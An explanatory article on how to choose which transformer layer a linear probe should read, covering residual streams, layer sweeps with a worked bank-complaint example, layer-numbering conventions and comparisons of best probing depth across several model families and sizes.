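# Choosing which transformer layer to read with a probe

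## Transformer layers, probes and the layer sweep

A probe is a small classifier that takes a language model's internal activations as input and predicts some property of the text, such as whether a statement is true or a request is harmful. Researchers train only the probe, often on a few thousand labelled examples, and leave the language model unchanged. Running the trained probe adds almost no computation because the model computes the activations anyway. The model produces activations at every layer, and large models have dozens of layers (GPT-3 has 96), so whoever trains a probe has to choose which layer to read. The same training method can work well at one layer and poorly at another.

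### From tokens to hidden states

A decoder language model, the type behind most chatbots, takes in text as tokens (words or pieces of words) and predicts the next token. It first looks up an embedding for each token, a list of *d* numbers that depends on that token alone. The embeddings then pass through a stack of *L* layers. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) studies Gaperon, a model with *L* = 32 and *d* = 4,096, and the worked example below uses the same dimensions.

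A layer, which many papers call a block, has two parts. Attention moves information between token positions. A feedforward network then transforms the vector at each position separately. Neither part replaces the vector it receives; each computes an update and adds it on. Lombardo, Trimigno and Cagnoni (2026), in *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models*, write this as

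$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \Delta_\ell^{\text{attention}} + \Delta_\ell^{\text{feedforward}}$$

where $h_0$ is the embedding and $h_L$ the vector after the last layer. The order matters a little: as the equations in *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (2026) spell out, the feedforward network works on the vector with the attention update already in it.

Elhage, Nanda and colleagues call this running vector the residual stream in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (2021). At any depth, it is the embedding plus everything the layers so far have added. A probe usually reads a hidden state, which is the value of the residual stream at one token position after a given layer.

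A later hidden state doesn't necessarily contain more information than an earlier one. Layers only add to the stream, and Elhage and colleagues say that information, such as a property written by layer 12, persists unless a later layer actively deletes it. But they also saw hints of deletion, in that some attention heads and neurons appear to write the negative of what they read. Deletion is plausible because space in the stream is scarce. They estimate that by layer 25 of a 50-layer model, the feedforward neurons in the earlier layers outnumber the stream's dimensions by about 100 to 1.

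The token position matters too. In a decoder, attention brings in information only from earlier positions, so only the last token's hidden state can depend on the whole input. Many researchers therefore probe the last token, while others average the states of all tokens. At $h_0$, however, the last token's vector contains no information about the rest of the text. If every example ends in a full stop, a probe on that vector receives the embedding of a full stop each time and can do no better than chance.

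After the last layer the model turns $h_L$ into a prediction:

$$p(\text{next token}) = \text{softmax}(W_U \, \text{LN}(h_L))$$

LN is a final normalization, which rescales the vector. The unembedding matrix $W_U$ has one row for each token in the vocabulary, and multiplying by it gives one score per token. Softmax turns these scores into probabilities. Only $h_L$ goes through these steps. The other hidden states affect the output through the layers above them.

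### The linear probe

For a yes-or-no property, a linear probe computes

$$p(\text{yes}) = \sigma(w \cdot h + b), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

A linear probe multiplies each number in the hidden state by a weight, adds up the results and a constant *b*, and converts the total into a probability. With *d* = 4,096, it has 4,097 numbers to learn. For more than two classes, *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (Alain and Bengio, 2016) uses the general form softmax(*Wh* + *b*), with one row of weights per class. Training adjusts the weights to minimize cross-entropy, a loss that grows as the probe gives less probability to the right label. The problem is convex, so training can't get stuck in a local minimum that is worse than the global one. This helps when comparing layers, because a bad score at layer 9 can't be due to unlucky initial weights.

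A property is linearly decodable from a hidden state if a linear classifier can predict it from that state on examples it has not seen. The result depends on the probe as well as the hidden state, and *Designing and Interpreting Probes* (Hewitt, 2019) shows how this can affect a comparison of layers. Several studies had found that probes for parts of speech did better on the first layer of ELMo, an older recurrent language model, than on the second. Hewitt trained the same probes on a control task that gave every word in the vocabulary a random label, so a probe could succeed only by memorizing words. Probes on the first layer were 0.6 points more accurate on real parts of speech, but the gap between their accuracy on the real and control tasks was 5.4 points smaller than for the second layer. They may have scored higher only because word identity is easier to decode so close to the input.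 Hewitt says this reopens the question but does not settle it. In the same experiments, linear probes memorized much less than multi-layer ones, which is one good reason to prefer them.

A model does not necessarily use a property that a probe can decode. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) tested this in *Amnesic Probing* on BERT, a model that predicts missing words from the text on both sides. They fitted a linear probe for a property, projected its direction out of the hidden states, and repeated this until no linear probe could beat guessing the most common label. Then they checked whether BERT could still predict words. Probes had found the starts and ends of phrases with 85% and 83% accuracy, against about 59% for guessing, but removing that information left word prediction accuracy unchanged at 94%. Removing fine-grained parts of speech cut it to 12%, while removing the same number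 of random directions cut it only to 56%. Across the six properties they tried, they detected no correlation between probe accuracy and importance to the model. This may not matter to someone who only wants a working detector, but it does matter to anyone who assumes that the best layer for a probe is the layer where the model uses the property.

### A layer sweep, step by step

A layer sweep trains the same kind of probe separately at every layer and compares the scores. In an invented example, a bank wants to pick out complaints from its incoming email. Its staff have labelled 3,000 messages, half of them complaints, and it uses a model with 32 layers and 4,096-dimensional hidden states.

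The bank first splits the messages at random into 2,000 for training, 500 for validation and 500 for testing. It then runs each message through the model once and saves the last token's hidden state after every layer. That comes to about 393 million numbers, or just under 0.8 gigabytes at two bytes each. Saving them is worth the disk space because reading saved states is much faster than recomputing them. With an image network, Alain and Bengio could process about 100 examples a second by running the network and 6,000 a second by reading saved features. The sweep thus needs one pass of the messages through the big model and 32 probe fits, which take little compute.

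Each fit uses only the training messages. With 2,000 points in 4,096 dimensions, a flat boundary can almost always separate the two classes perfectly, even with shuffled labels. Training scores will therefore be very high at every layer and can't show which layer is better. The usual remedy is to penalize large weights and score the probe on messages it has not seen.

The three sets of data have different jobs:

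- The training set fits the probe's weights.
- The validation set serves for choices, such as how strong to make the penalty and which layer to keep.
- The test set serves once, after all the choices, to estimate how well the finished probe will do on new messages of the same kind.

If the bank chose its layer by the test scores, the chosen layer's score would no longer be a fair estimate of the probe's performance on new data, because the highest of 32 noisy scores tends to be high partly by chance.

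Many studies score probes by AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. This is the chance that the probe gives a randomly picked positive example a higher score than a randomly picked negative one, with ties counting half. Suppose a probe for complaints gives three complaints scores of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and three other messages scores of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.2. Of the nine pairs of a complaint and another message, the probe ranks eight correctly and one wrongly (0.4 against 0.6), so its AUROC is 8/9, or 0.89. Chance is 0.5 and a perfect ranking is 1. Below 0.5, the probe ranks more pairs wrongly than correctly, which can happen on data unlike its training set.

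Accuracy also depends on a cut-off. With a cut-off of 0.5, the same six scores give four right answers out of six. Subtracting 0.5 from every score while keeping the same cut-off lowers accuracy to three out of six but leaves the AUROC unchanged. Accuracy should also be compared with the result of always guessing the most common label. Elazar and colleagues' probe for named entities reached 93.5%, higher than their phrase probes, but always guessing the most common label scores 86.1% on that task. A classifier that gives every example the same score has an AUROC of 0.5, however imbalanced the classes are.

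The bank now has 32 validation scores. Here are nine of them:

| Layer | Relative depth | Validation AUROC (invented) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3% | 0.61 |
| 4 | 13% | 0.70 |
| 8 | 25% | 0.81 |
| 12 | 38% | 0.90 |
| 16 | 50% | 0.93 |
| 20 | 63% | 0.94 |
| 24 | 75% | 0.93 |
| 28 | 88% | 0.91 |
| 32 | 100% | 0.88 |

Relative depth is the layer's number divided by the number of layers. It puts models of different depths on one axis, so layer 20 of 32 sits at the same point as layer 50 of 80. Layer 20 has the highest score, so the bank keeps that probe, runs it on the test set and gets an AUROC of, say, 0.93. If the bank had read the last layer by default, its probe would have put about 12% of complaint and non-complaint pairs in the wrong order on the validation data, compared with 6% for layer 20's probe. The choice between layers 16, 20 and 24 is much less clear, because an AUROC near 0.94 from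 250 complaints and 250 other messages has a standard error of about 0.01, which is as large as the gaps between these layers' scores.

### Counting layers, and the last one in particular

"Layer 16" refers to different vectors in different papers. Lombardo and colleagues number the embedding 0, so their $h_{16}$ is the output of the sixteenth layer. *From Directions to Cones* (2025) indexes the state at the start of each layer, so the embedding is number 1 and the output of the sixteenth layer is number 17. Odonnat, Gnassounou and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Transformer Representations Layer by Layer, Module by Module*, count layers from 0, so the sixteenth layer is their layer 15. Their relative depth also differs slightly, because 0% is the output of the first layer, whereas dividing Lombardo and colleagues' index by *L* would put the embedding at 0%.

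A one-layer error moves a probe by about 3% of the depth of a 32-layer model, which hardly matters where the layer-sweep curve is flat. It matters more when someone applies another team's trained probe weights one layer off.

Software has its own convention for numbering layers. Transformers, Hugging Face's widely used library for loading open models, returns a list called `hidden_states`. According to Hugging Face's *Model outputs*, the list holds the embedding output followed by one entry per layer, so a 32-layer model yields 33 entries, and entry 16, counting from 0, is the output of the sixteenth layer.

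Hugging Face warns that the final entry does not always match the separate output `last_hidden_state`, because some models apply normalization or other processing to the last state before returning it. Whether a user gets $h_L$ or LN($h_L$) therefore depends on the model and needs to be checked. vLLM, a program for running models at high speed, always returns the last layer's output without the final normalization when a user requests layer $L$, where $L$ is the number of layers (vLLM, *Hidden State Extraction*).

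Multiplying the final entry by the unembedding matrix shows whether it has already been normalized. If the result equals the model's next-token scores, it has, though the test must allow for the rescaling that a few models apply to the scores afterwards. The difference is probably small for most probes, but normalization divides each vector by a measure of its own size, and a linear probe cannot undo that. If a sweep mixes the two versions, only its last point comes from normalized vectors. This matters because people usually want to compare the last layer with the others.

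### Why the last layer became the default

Alain and Bengio introduced linear probes under that name in 2016, using image classifiers, and compared the probes to thermometers placed at many points in a network. In ResNet-50, trained to sort photographs into 1,000 classes, they fitted a probe for those same classes after each of 16 successive blocks. The probes misclassified 94% of validation images after the first block, 76% after the seventh and 31% after the last. The error rate rose only once from one block to the next, by one point. Probes on Inception v3 showed the same steady improvement.

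Part of that fall may come from the set-up. ResNet-50 gets wider as it gets deeper, so the first probe had 256 features to work with and the last had 2,048. Width can't be the whole story, though, because the error also fell within stretches of constant width, for instance from 77% to 51% across the six blocks with 1,024 features. (A transformer's residual stream has the same width at every layer, which removes this complication.)

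Alain and Bengio point out that the improvement is odd in terms of information theory. Each layer computes its output from the layer before, so it can lose information about the image but never gain any. Only the form of the information improves. The training loss directly pushes the last layer to make the classes linearly separable, and the classes become partly separable in earlier layers as a by-product.

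The result fitted the common habit of taking features from the end of a network. That habit makes sense for a network like ResNet-50, because the probe predicts exactly the labels that the network learned to predict. Odonnat and colleagues write that the last layer may well be best in a model trained for a single task, but need not be in one trained to generalize across tasks. A language model's loss trains $h_L$ to predict the next token, which is a different task from predicting the bank's label. The information argument also changes, because attention brings material from other positions into the last token's state, so that state can gain information with depth as well as lose it. The image results don't show which layer of a language model makes a property like "this is a complaint" easiest to read. In *Layer by Layer*, Skean, Arefin and colleagues (2025) scored every layer of several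 language models on text tasks and found that the middle layers often beat the last.

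## Layer sweeps on text benchmarks

If middle layers often beat the last one, the size of the gain determines whether a layer sweep is worthwhile. Half a point of accuracy would hardly justify a sweep, while ten points would make it a mistake to read the last layer by default. The two broadest comparisons on text tasks measure different things, and their results fall near opposite ends of that range.

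### The BERT period

Researchers were sweeping the layers of language models by 2019, though that work is now mainly of historical interest. Liu, Gardner and colleagues (2019) used probes to find out what linguistic knowledge such models hold. Tenney, Das and Pavlick (2019), in *BERT Rediscovers the Classical NLP Pipeline*, tried to find out where they hold it. Odonnat and colleagues summarize Tenney and colleagues' result as showing that BERT represents the steps of the traditional language-processing pipeline, from parts of speech up to sentence structure and meaning, in identifiable places. Skean and colleagues cite both studies for the view that BERT's middle layers are best for reading features such as parts of speech and semantic roles (who did what to whom).

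Testing more models produced less consistent results. In *LMMS Reloaded*, Loureiro, Jorge and Camacho-Collados (2022) probed 14 variants of BERT and similar models for word senses, such as whether "mouse" means the rodent or the computer device. Performance varied across layers and models in ways they had not expected, and their method combines all the layers instead of picking one.

Much of this work concerned properties of single words, in models that are small by today's standards. It gave people a good reason to try layers below the last one, but it shows little about how much this would help when classifying whole messages with a modern decoder.

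### The best layer against the last on 32 tasks

Skean and colleagues tested every layer of a model on 32 English tasks from the Massive Text Embedding Benchmark (MTEB), a public collection of tasks for comparing text embeddings. A text embedding is one vector that represents a whole text, unlike the token embeddings at the bottom of a model. They used each layer's output as the text embedding. The tasks cover classification, clustering, reranking (ordering candidate texts by relevance) and comparing pairs of sentences.

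Their main plot covers three small models with different architectures: Pythia-410M, a decoder transformer with 410 million parameters; Mamba-370M, which replaces attention with a running state that it updates token by token; and BERT-base. They also study other models, including Llama3 and LLM2Vec, which adapts models like Llama3 to use context from both sides of each token.

Skean and colleagues averaged the main scores from the 32 tasks at each layer, giving one curve per model over relative depth. In nearly every task, some intermediate layer scored higher than the last one. They report an average absolute improvement of between 2% and 16%, with the best layer often around mid-depth. In the slides for a conference talk on the paper, they advise testing the layers between 20% and 70% of the depth.

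The 16-point gain is in an average of several kinds of score, although Skean and colleagues call it accuracy in their introduction. MTEB scores classification by accuracy, clustering by how well the clusters match the true categories, and sentence similarity by a correlation. A gain of 16 points also cannot be typical, because it would cover most of the range in their plot, where the averages for all models and layers lie roughly between 0.35 and 0.55. They do not make clear whether the gains of 2 to 16 points vary across models or across tasks.

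The best layer in this comparison is the one with the highest benchmark score, and choosing it that way makes it look better than it is. Skean and colleagues also picked a layer for each task without using labels. One of the measures they used was DiME, which is based on how well a layer's vectors match up two garbled copies of the same text. Choosing layers by DiME raised Pythia-410M's average score by 3% over the last layer. This is a more realistic estimate of the gain because the choice didn't use the task labels. In the talk, Skean and colleagues quote 5–10% for a similar rule that picks the layer with the lowest entropy, a measure of how widely the token vectors spread out.

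### Nine newer models on 24 classification tasks

Odonnat and colleagues ran a test that is closer to what someone training a probe does, because every task is classification and every score is the accuracy of a linear probe. They used nine models: Qwen3 (1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters), Llama3 (1, 3 and 8 billion) and Gemma3 (1, 4 and 12 billion). The 24 tasks come from the multilingual version of MTEB and cover 31 languages, with texts ranging from Bulgarian shop reviews to Italian legal cases.

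Each text's vector is the average of the hidden states of all its tokens, excluding special tokens such as the start-of-text marker. The benchmark then draws a small training set of 8 to 16 texts per label, fits a linear probe with a penalty on large weights, and measures the probe's accuracy on the test texts. It repeats this process ten times. A layer's score is its test accuracy averaged over the 24 tasks.

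The nine models have 284 layers between them. Odonnat and colleagues read eight places in each layer, of which the residual stream is one, so the 24 tasks took 54,528 evaluations. They express the benefit of changing layers as a gain over the residual stream after the last layer. If acc(ℓ) is the test accuracy of a probe on the residual stream after layer ℓ, the oracle gain for layers is

$$G_{\text{layer}} = \max_{\ell}\,\big[\text{acc}(\ell) - \text{acc}(L)\big]$$

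They call it an oracle gain because picking that layer requires knowing the test results. They also define a joint oracle gain, which takes the maximum over all layers and all eight places within them. Since the last layer is one of the candidates, an oracle gain cannot be negative. A positive value is therefore weak evidence for middle layers, and only its size is informative.

Comparing the last layer with a fixed layer is a fairer test than comparing it with the best layer from a sweep, because the fixed layer can score lower than the last. The following table compares the residual stream after the last layer with the residual stream at 60% depth. In the 32-layer Llama3 8B, for example, that is the output of the nineteenth layer.

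| Model | Last layer (% correct) | 60% depth (% correct) | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 1.7B | 55.5 | 56.1 | +0.6 |
| Qwen3 4B | 56.6 | 56.7 | +0.1 |
| Qwen3 8B | 57.6 | 58.3 | +0.7 |
| Llama3 1B | 56.6 | 55.5 | −1.1 |
| Llama3 3B | 58.9 | 59.7 | +0.8 |
| Llama3 8B | 59.9 | 61.3 | +1.3 |
| Gemma3 1B | 59.1 | 59.3 | +0.2 |
| Gemma3 4B | 60.9 | 61.7 | +0.8 |
| Gemma3 12B | 61.5 | 62.6 | +1.0 |

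(Two of the differences are 0.1 off what the columns give, presumably because of rounding.)

Eight of the nine models did better at 60% depth, but the average gain was only about half a point. The exception, Llama3 1B, did worse because of two small datasets. Its score fell by 19.2 points on siSwati news (80 texts) and by 14.5 points on Italian legal cases (221 texts). On the other 22 tasks, it gained about 0.4 points on average.

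Odonnat and colleagues chose the 60% depth after seeing where probes on a different vector inside the layer did best. This probably inflates the result very little, since they used one depth for all nine models and did not tune it to the residual stream. For the same reasons, the residual stream may do better at another depth. Its best layer, chosen separately for each model with hindsight, recovered 39.3% of the joint oracle gain on average. The joint gain averages 2.9 points, so the best residual-stream layer gained about 1.1 points.

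Changing both the layer and the place within it gained more. The feedforward network's normalized input at 60% depth beat the residual stream after the last layer in all nine models, by 2.4 points on average.

### Large differences between tasks

Averaged over the nine models, moving from the last layer to 60% depth raised accuracy by 8.9 points on a Polish sentiment task and lowered it by 5.4 points on the Italian legal cases. Accuracy rose on 15 tasks and fell on 9. If the 24 tasks are a sample of the tasks people might care about, the average gain of 0.5 points has a standard error of about 0.7, so the last layer could easily have done better on another 24 tasks.

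The changes seem to depend on the type of task. All eight sentiment tasks improved, by 3.8 points on average. Of the ten topic tasks, four fell by 2 to 5 points and the other six barely changed. On the Polish sentiment task and the Bulgarian shop reviews, all nine models gained between 2 and 11 points. This grouping comes from looking at the results, so it needs a test on new tasks, but it fits the idea that different properties are easiest to read at different depths.

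The effect of moving to 60% depth also depends on the model. On a task that sorts tweets by topic, the three Qwen3 models lost 8 to 11 points, while the three Llama3 models lost less than one. On another task, which sorts encyclopedia entries into categories, Qwen3 4B lost 8.9 points, while all three Llama3 models gained 1 to 2.

Some tasks could hardly have shown a difference between layers, and they pull the average gain towards zero. On a task of judging whether a Swedish sentence is acceptable, for example, the probes averaged 50.2% at the last layer and 50.5% at 60% depth, both close to chance.

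### Why one study finds large gains and the other small ones

A small part of the gap comes from comparing a best layer with a fixed one. Even when Odonnat and colleagues chose the best layer with hindsight, the gain was only about 1.1 points, below the range that Skean and colleagues give.

The models also differ. The three in Skean and colleagues' main plot have at most 410 million parameters, and only one is a decoder transformer, while the nine newer models are all decoders with at least a billion parameters. Size alone probably doesn't explain the gap, because the oracle gains grew with model size in the Qwen3 and Llama3 families. If that trend held for smaller models, those as small as Pythia-410M would gain less from a change of layer. Architecture or training may still contribute to the gap.

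The tasks are a more likely cause. Only the classification tasks in MTEB train a probe. Clustering, reranking and sentence comparison use the distances between vectors directly. A few large dimensions unrelated to the task can distort those distances, whereas a trained probe can learn to give them little weight. A layer may therefore be poor for clustering but good for a probe. For someone building a complaint detector, the classification scores are more relevant than the average over all 32 tasks.

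The probes of Odonnat and colleagues also differ somewhat from the bank's probe. With 8 to 16 texts per label, a probe with thousands of weights can't learn to ignore much irrelevant variation. Its accuracy depends on how prominent a property is in the vector, and a property can be linearly decodable without being prominent. The benchmark also applies the same regularization penalty at every layer. Hidden states can differ in size between layers, and unless they are rescaled, a fixed penalty constrains a probe on short vectors more than a probe on long ones. With 2,000 training messages, both effects should be weaker, and the differences between layers may well be smaller.

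Pooling, the step that turns many token states into one vector, is another possible cause. Odonnat and colleagues averaged over tokens, while Skean and colleagues do not specify in their description of the setup how they pooled for the benchmark. In *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models*, Rizwan, Haider and colleagues (2026) found that the choice can change the shape of a layer curve, using a test that needs no probe. They gave models a sentence, a paraphrase of it, and a third sentence that shares many of its words but means something else, and counted how often the sentence and its paraphrase were the closest pair. The success rate often dipped in the middle layers and recovered in later layers when they averaged over tokens, but mostly stagnated or rose slowly over the same middle layers when they used the last token.

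The two studies may define "the last layer" differently. Odonnat and colleagues read the output of the last layer before the final normalization. In their talk, Skean and colleagues recommend Hugging Face's list of hidden states, whose last entry is normalized in some models. If they used that list for the benchmark, the normalization probably made a large gain over the last layer less likely, because normalized vectors did better than the residual stream at the same depth in the newer study.

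No experiment has changed these factors one at a time, so how much each contributes to the gap is unknown. The mixture of tasks seems the most likely main cause, because it changes what the score measures.

### A sweep that found a dip in the middle

Rizwan and colleagues also ran MTEB at every layer of Llama 3.2, Gemma 3 and two text-embedding models, and found a different curve. Scores for classification, retrieval (finding relevant documents) and sentence similarity rose from the early layers towards the middle, fell or stalled at around 40–60% of the depth, and recovered near the top. Reranking scores stayed almost constant, and clustering scores generally improved with depth, though noisily. The best scores usually came from the last few layers, but not reliably from the very last.

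This counts against the claim that the best layer is near mid-depth. The models overlap with those in the newer study, whose two smaller Llama3 models are Llama 3.2. Both results can still be right, because the last layer can be worse than a layer at 60% depth even when the best layer is at 90%. The table above compares only two depths, so it can't rule that out.

Pooling might also account for some of the disagreement here. Odonnat and colleagues dropped special tokens before averaging, while Rizwan and colleagues define their average over every token in the input. An unusually large vector at the start of the text would distort that average, and if it were unusually large only in the middle layers, it could produce a dip there, though neither study tests this.

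All three sweeps indicate that the last layer is not a safe default. Together, they support reading from somewhere below it, but not specifically from the middle.

### In points of accuracy

For decoders with 1 to 12 billion parameters, a linear probe on the residual stream gains about half a percentage point of accuracy from reading a middle layer, at 60% depth. That is five more correct answers per thousand texts. Choosing the best layer in hindsight raises the gain to about eleven per thousand. Larger figures come from averages that include tasks without a probe, or from reading a different vector inside the layer.

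Half a point is small next to the effect of most other choices. At the last layer, Llama3 8B scored 3.3 points higher than Llama3 1B. Google's Gemini Embedding, a model built for text embeddings, averages 71.6% on the same 24 tasks, about nine points more than Gemma3 12B at 60% depth. But Gemma3 12B scored only 0.6 points higher than Gemma3 4B at the last layer, and the 4B model at 60% depth (61.7%) beat the 12B model at its last layer (61.5%).

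Reading a middle layer also takes less computation than reading the last one if the model runs only to feed the probe, because the run can stop at that layer. Stopping at 60% depth skips about 40% of the layers. Skean and colleagues count the shorter running time among the benefits of middle layers. There is no saving when the model has to write an answer anyway, as it does when a probe monitors a chatbot.

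The average is a poor guide to any one task. Judging by these tasks, switching to a middle layer might add 2 to 9 points when classifying sentiment but could lose several points when classifying texts by topic.

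## How the best layer differs across model families and sizes

The simplest ways to carry a good layer choice from one model to another without repeating the sweep are to keep the same relative depth, such as 70%, or the same distance from the top, such as 10 layers below the last. In a 32-layer model both rules give layer 22, but in an 80-layer model the first gives layer 56 and the second gives layer 70. The choice between the rules therefore matters most for the deepest models, where a full sweep also takes the most compute.

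### Best layers in four model families

*Scaling Laws for Safety Probes* (Wu and Wei, 2026) reports the most systematic comparison across model sizes. It covers seven base models from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 family, ranging from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. Base models have learned to predict text but have had no further training to act as assistants. The probes classified statements as true or false. The statements came in pairs that differ only in the answer, so a probe can't succeed by detecting topic or style. For example, one statement says that Bruce Darnell served in the United States Army, which is true, and the other says that he served in the Marine Corps.

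Wu and Wei read the hidden state of the last token, which in Qwen2.5's chat format is a line break just before the assistant's reply would start. They trained a linear probe on every layer with 100,000 labelled statements. The first layer's probe performed near chance at every model size. The error then fell to a minimum at 64–80% of the depth and rose again towards the last layer.

They also trained single-layer probes on four other families (Qwen3.5, Gemma-4, Ministral-3 and OLMo-3), but tried only five depths (40%, 60%, 70%, 80% and 100%), or eight for Gemma-4, and chose one for each training run. They do not specify which data they used to choose the depth. The 64–80% range therefore comes only from Qwen2.5.

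*Prompt Embedding Probes (PEP)* (Mrykhin and Malykh, 2026) mainly presents a method that adds a few trainable vectors to the model's input, but it also compares layers for detecting hallucinations (here, the model's own wrong answers) in three sizes of Qwen3, the generation after Qwen2.5. The questions came from TriviaQA (short factual questions), GSM8K (school mathematics) and MedQA (multiple-choice medical questions). The probes read the hidden state either just before the model began its answer or at the second-to-last token once the answer was complete. For each model size, the paper reports the median of the best layers on the three datasets.

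In *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures*, Subhnil, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026) also worked with Qwen3. They had the 4B and 8B models reason through hard mathematics problems and trained probes to predict whether the final answer would be correct. They scored a probe at each layer and chose layers 23 and 24 for both models.

Only Odonnat and colleagues compared model families under identical conditions. Middle layers gave small average gains across their 24 text classification tasks. The best depth was around 70% for the Qwen3 models and near 50% for Llama 3 and Gemma 3. These depths are for the normalized input to the feedforward network, not the residual stream, with vectors averaged over all the tokens of a text.

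The table puts these results together. The last column counts how many layers lie above the best one.

| Family | Size | Task | Best layer | Relative depth | Distance from top |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 | 0.5B | True or false statement | 16 of 24 | 67% | 8 |
| Qwen2.5 | 1.5B | True or false statement | 18 of 28 | 64% | 10 |
| Qwen2.5 | 3B | True or false statement | 27 of 36 | 75% | 9 |
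| Qwen2.5 | 7B | True or false statement | 19 of 28 | 68% | 9 |
| Qwen2.5 | 14B | True or false statement | 31 of 48 | 65% | 17 |
| Qwen2.5 | 32B | True or false statement | 45 of 64 | 70% | 19 |
| Qwen2.5 | 72B | True or false statement | 64 of 80 | 80% | 16 |
| Qwen3 | 0.6B | Own answer wrong, before or after answering | 19 of 28 (median) | 68% | 9 |
| Qwen3 | 8B | Own answer wrong, before or after answering | 25 of 36 (median) | 69% | 11 |
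| Qwen3 | 32B | Own answer wrong, before answering | 53 of 64 (median) | 83% | 11 |
| Qwen3 | 32B | Own answer wrong, after answering | 57 of 64 (median) | 89% | 7 |
| Qwen3 | 4B and 8B | Own mathematics answer correct | 23 and 24 of 36 (chosen pair) | 64–67% | 12–13 |
| Qwen3 | 1.7B to 8B | 24 text classification tasks | not a residual-stream layer | around 70% | about 8–11 |
| Llama 3 | 1B to 8B | 24 text classification tasks | not a residual-stream layer | near 50% | about 8–16 |
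| Gemma 3 | 1B to 12B | 24 text classification tasks | not a residual-stream layer | near 50% | about 13–24 |

Some of these numbers could be one layer off because the studies may count layers differently, but an error of one layer would not change any of the comparisons below.

### Relative depth or distance from the top

Mrykhin and Malykh argue that the best layer's position is more stable when measured as distance from the last layer than as relative depth. From the smallest Qwen3 model to the largest, their median relative depth rose from 68% to 83% before the answer and to 89% after it, while the median distance stayed between 7 and 11 layers.

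The Qwen2.5 sweep is a good test of the claim because it covers more sizes and keeps the task the same. There the distance is far from constant. It is 8 to 10 layers in the four models with 24 to 36 layers, and 16 to 19 in the three models with 48 to 80. The relative depth varies too, from 64% to 80%, but the ranges of a percentage and a count of layers are hard to compare directly. A fairer test is to let each rule predict the best layer and count how many layers it misses by. For a model with *L* layers, the two rules are

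$$\ell = 0.7\,L \qquad \text{and} \qquad \ell = L - 10$$

The value of 70% is close to the average relative depth in the sweep, and 10 is the median distance, which minimizes the average miss of a fixed-distance rule on these models. From the smallest model to the largest, the relative-depth rule misses by 1, 2, 2, 1, 3, 0 and 8 layers, or 2.4 on average. The fixed-distance rule misses by 2, 0, 1, 1, 7, 9 and 6, or 3.7 on average. Relative depth does somewhat better on Qwen2.5, but it misses badly on the 72B model, whose best layer is about halfway between the two predictions.

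The relative-depth and constant-distance rules are hard to tell apart in small models. They predict layers 20 and 18, respectively, in a 28-layer model, and layers 25 and 26 in a 36-layer model. The medians for Qwen3 0.6B and 8B fit either rule to within a layer, so nearly all the evidence for a constant distance in Qwen3 comes from the 32B model. In Qwen2.5, relative depth fits the 14B and 32B models clearly better, while constant distance fits the 72B slightly better.

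Qwen2.5-32B and Qwen3-32B come from the same developer and both have 64 layers, but the best layer was 45 in Qwen2.5-32B and 53 or 57 in Qwen3-32B. No rule based only on the number of layers can predict both results. The gap must have another cause, such as the newer model's training or the difference between judging a written statement and judging the model's own answer.

Mrykhin and Malykh's results by dataset suggest that the best layer depends on the task. Taking medians over the three model sizes, they found that the best layer after answering was 15 layers from the top on TriviaQA, 9 on GSM8K and 3 on MedQA. Before answering, the distances were 15, 11 and 9. The distance from the top therefore isn't stable even within one model family. It probably looks steady across sizes largely because each size's figure is the median of three values, which may lie far apart.

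At least one of those values may also be meaningless. On MedQA, the linear probe for Qwen3-0.6B had an AUROC of 0.514, which is close to chance. If no layer gives a usable probe, which layer scores highest is random, and we can't learn anything about the model from its position. Taking the median reduces the effect of this but doesn't remove it, because one of the three values would still be random.

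Llama 3 and Gemma 3 provide some further evidence against a fixed distance from the top. The three Gemma 3 models have 26, 34 and 48 layers. If the best layer is near 50% depth in each, its distance from the top grows from about 13 layers to about 24. In the three Llama 3 models, which have 16, 28 and 32 layers, it would grow from about 8 to 16. These depths are approximate and are for a different vector inside the layer, so they are not conclusive for the residual stream, but they fit a constant relative depth better than a fixed distance.

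Taken together, the results favour relative depth as a starting point. They don't support treating 70% as a constant, even within the Qwen models.

### Whether larger models peak deeper

Larger models usually have later best layers because they have more layers. The Qwen2.5 results weakly suggest that the best layer's relative depth also increases with model size. The 72B model has the deepest peak, at 80%, but the 3B model has the second deepest, at 75%, and the 14B model has almost the shallowest. The rank correlation between size and relative depth is 0.57, but with only seven models, a correlation at least that strong in either direction would arise by chance about one time in five.

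Mrykhin and Malykh's medians rise with size as well, but again only because of the 32B model. Odonnat and colleagues describe the best depth as stable across the sizes they tested, up to 12 billion parameters. All these results are consistent with a shift that occurs only in much larger models, but also with no shift at all and one or two unusual models at the top of the range.

Models with more parameters usually also have more layers, which makes the two effects hard to separate. In Qwen2.5, however, the 1.5B and 7B models both have 28 layers, and their best layers are 18 and 19, respectively, although the 7B has about five times as many parameters. The 3B model has 36 layers, and its best layer is 27. In this small set, the number of layers predicts the best layer much better than the number of parameters does.

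Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B, which both have 36 layers, seem to fit the same pattern, since Subhnil and colleagues chose the same two layers for both. This is limited evidence, because researchers may read two models at the same layers to make them easier to compare, and those layers can be a sensible choice for both models without being the exact peak of either. The shared choice does suggest that the two curves are not far apart.

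Size still has a large effect on how well the probe works. Wu and Wei compared three pairs of models with equal numbers of layers, including the 1.5B and 7B, on six tasks. With the most labels available, the single-layer probe had a lower error on the larger model in all 18 comparisons, by about 40% on average. The layer-by-layer sweep gives best layers for only one of the pairs, and they were nearly the same in both models.

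### What the last layer costs at each size

Wu and Wei measure probe error as 1 − AUROC, the share of pairs of a true and a false statement that the probe ranks in the wrong order. Compared with the last layer, the best layer lowered this error by the following amounts:

| Qwen2.5 size | 0.5B | 1.5B | 3B | 7B | 14B | 32B | 72B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error saved | 0.084 | 0.085 | 0.056 | 0.049 | 0.022 | 0.025 | 0.018 |

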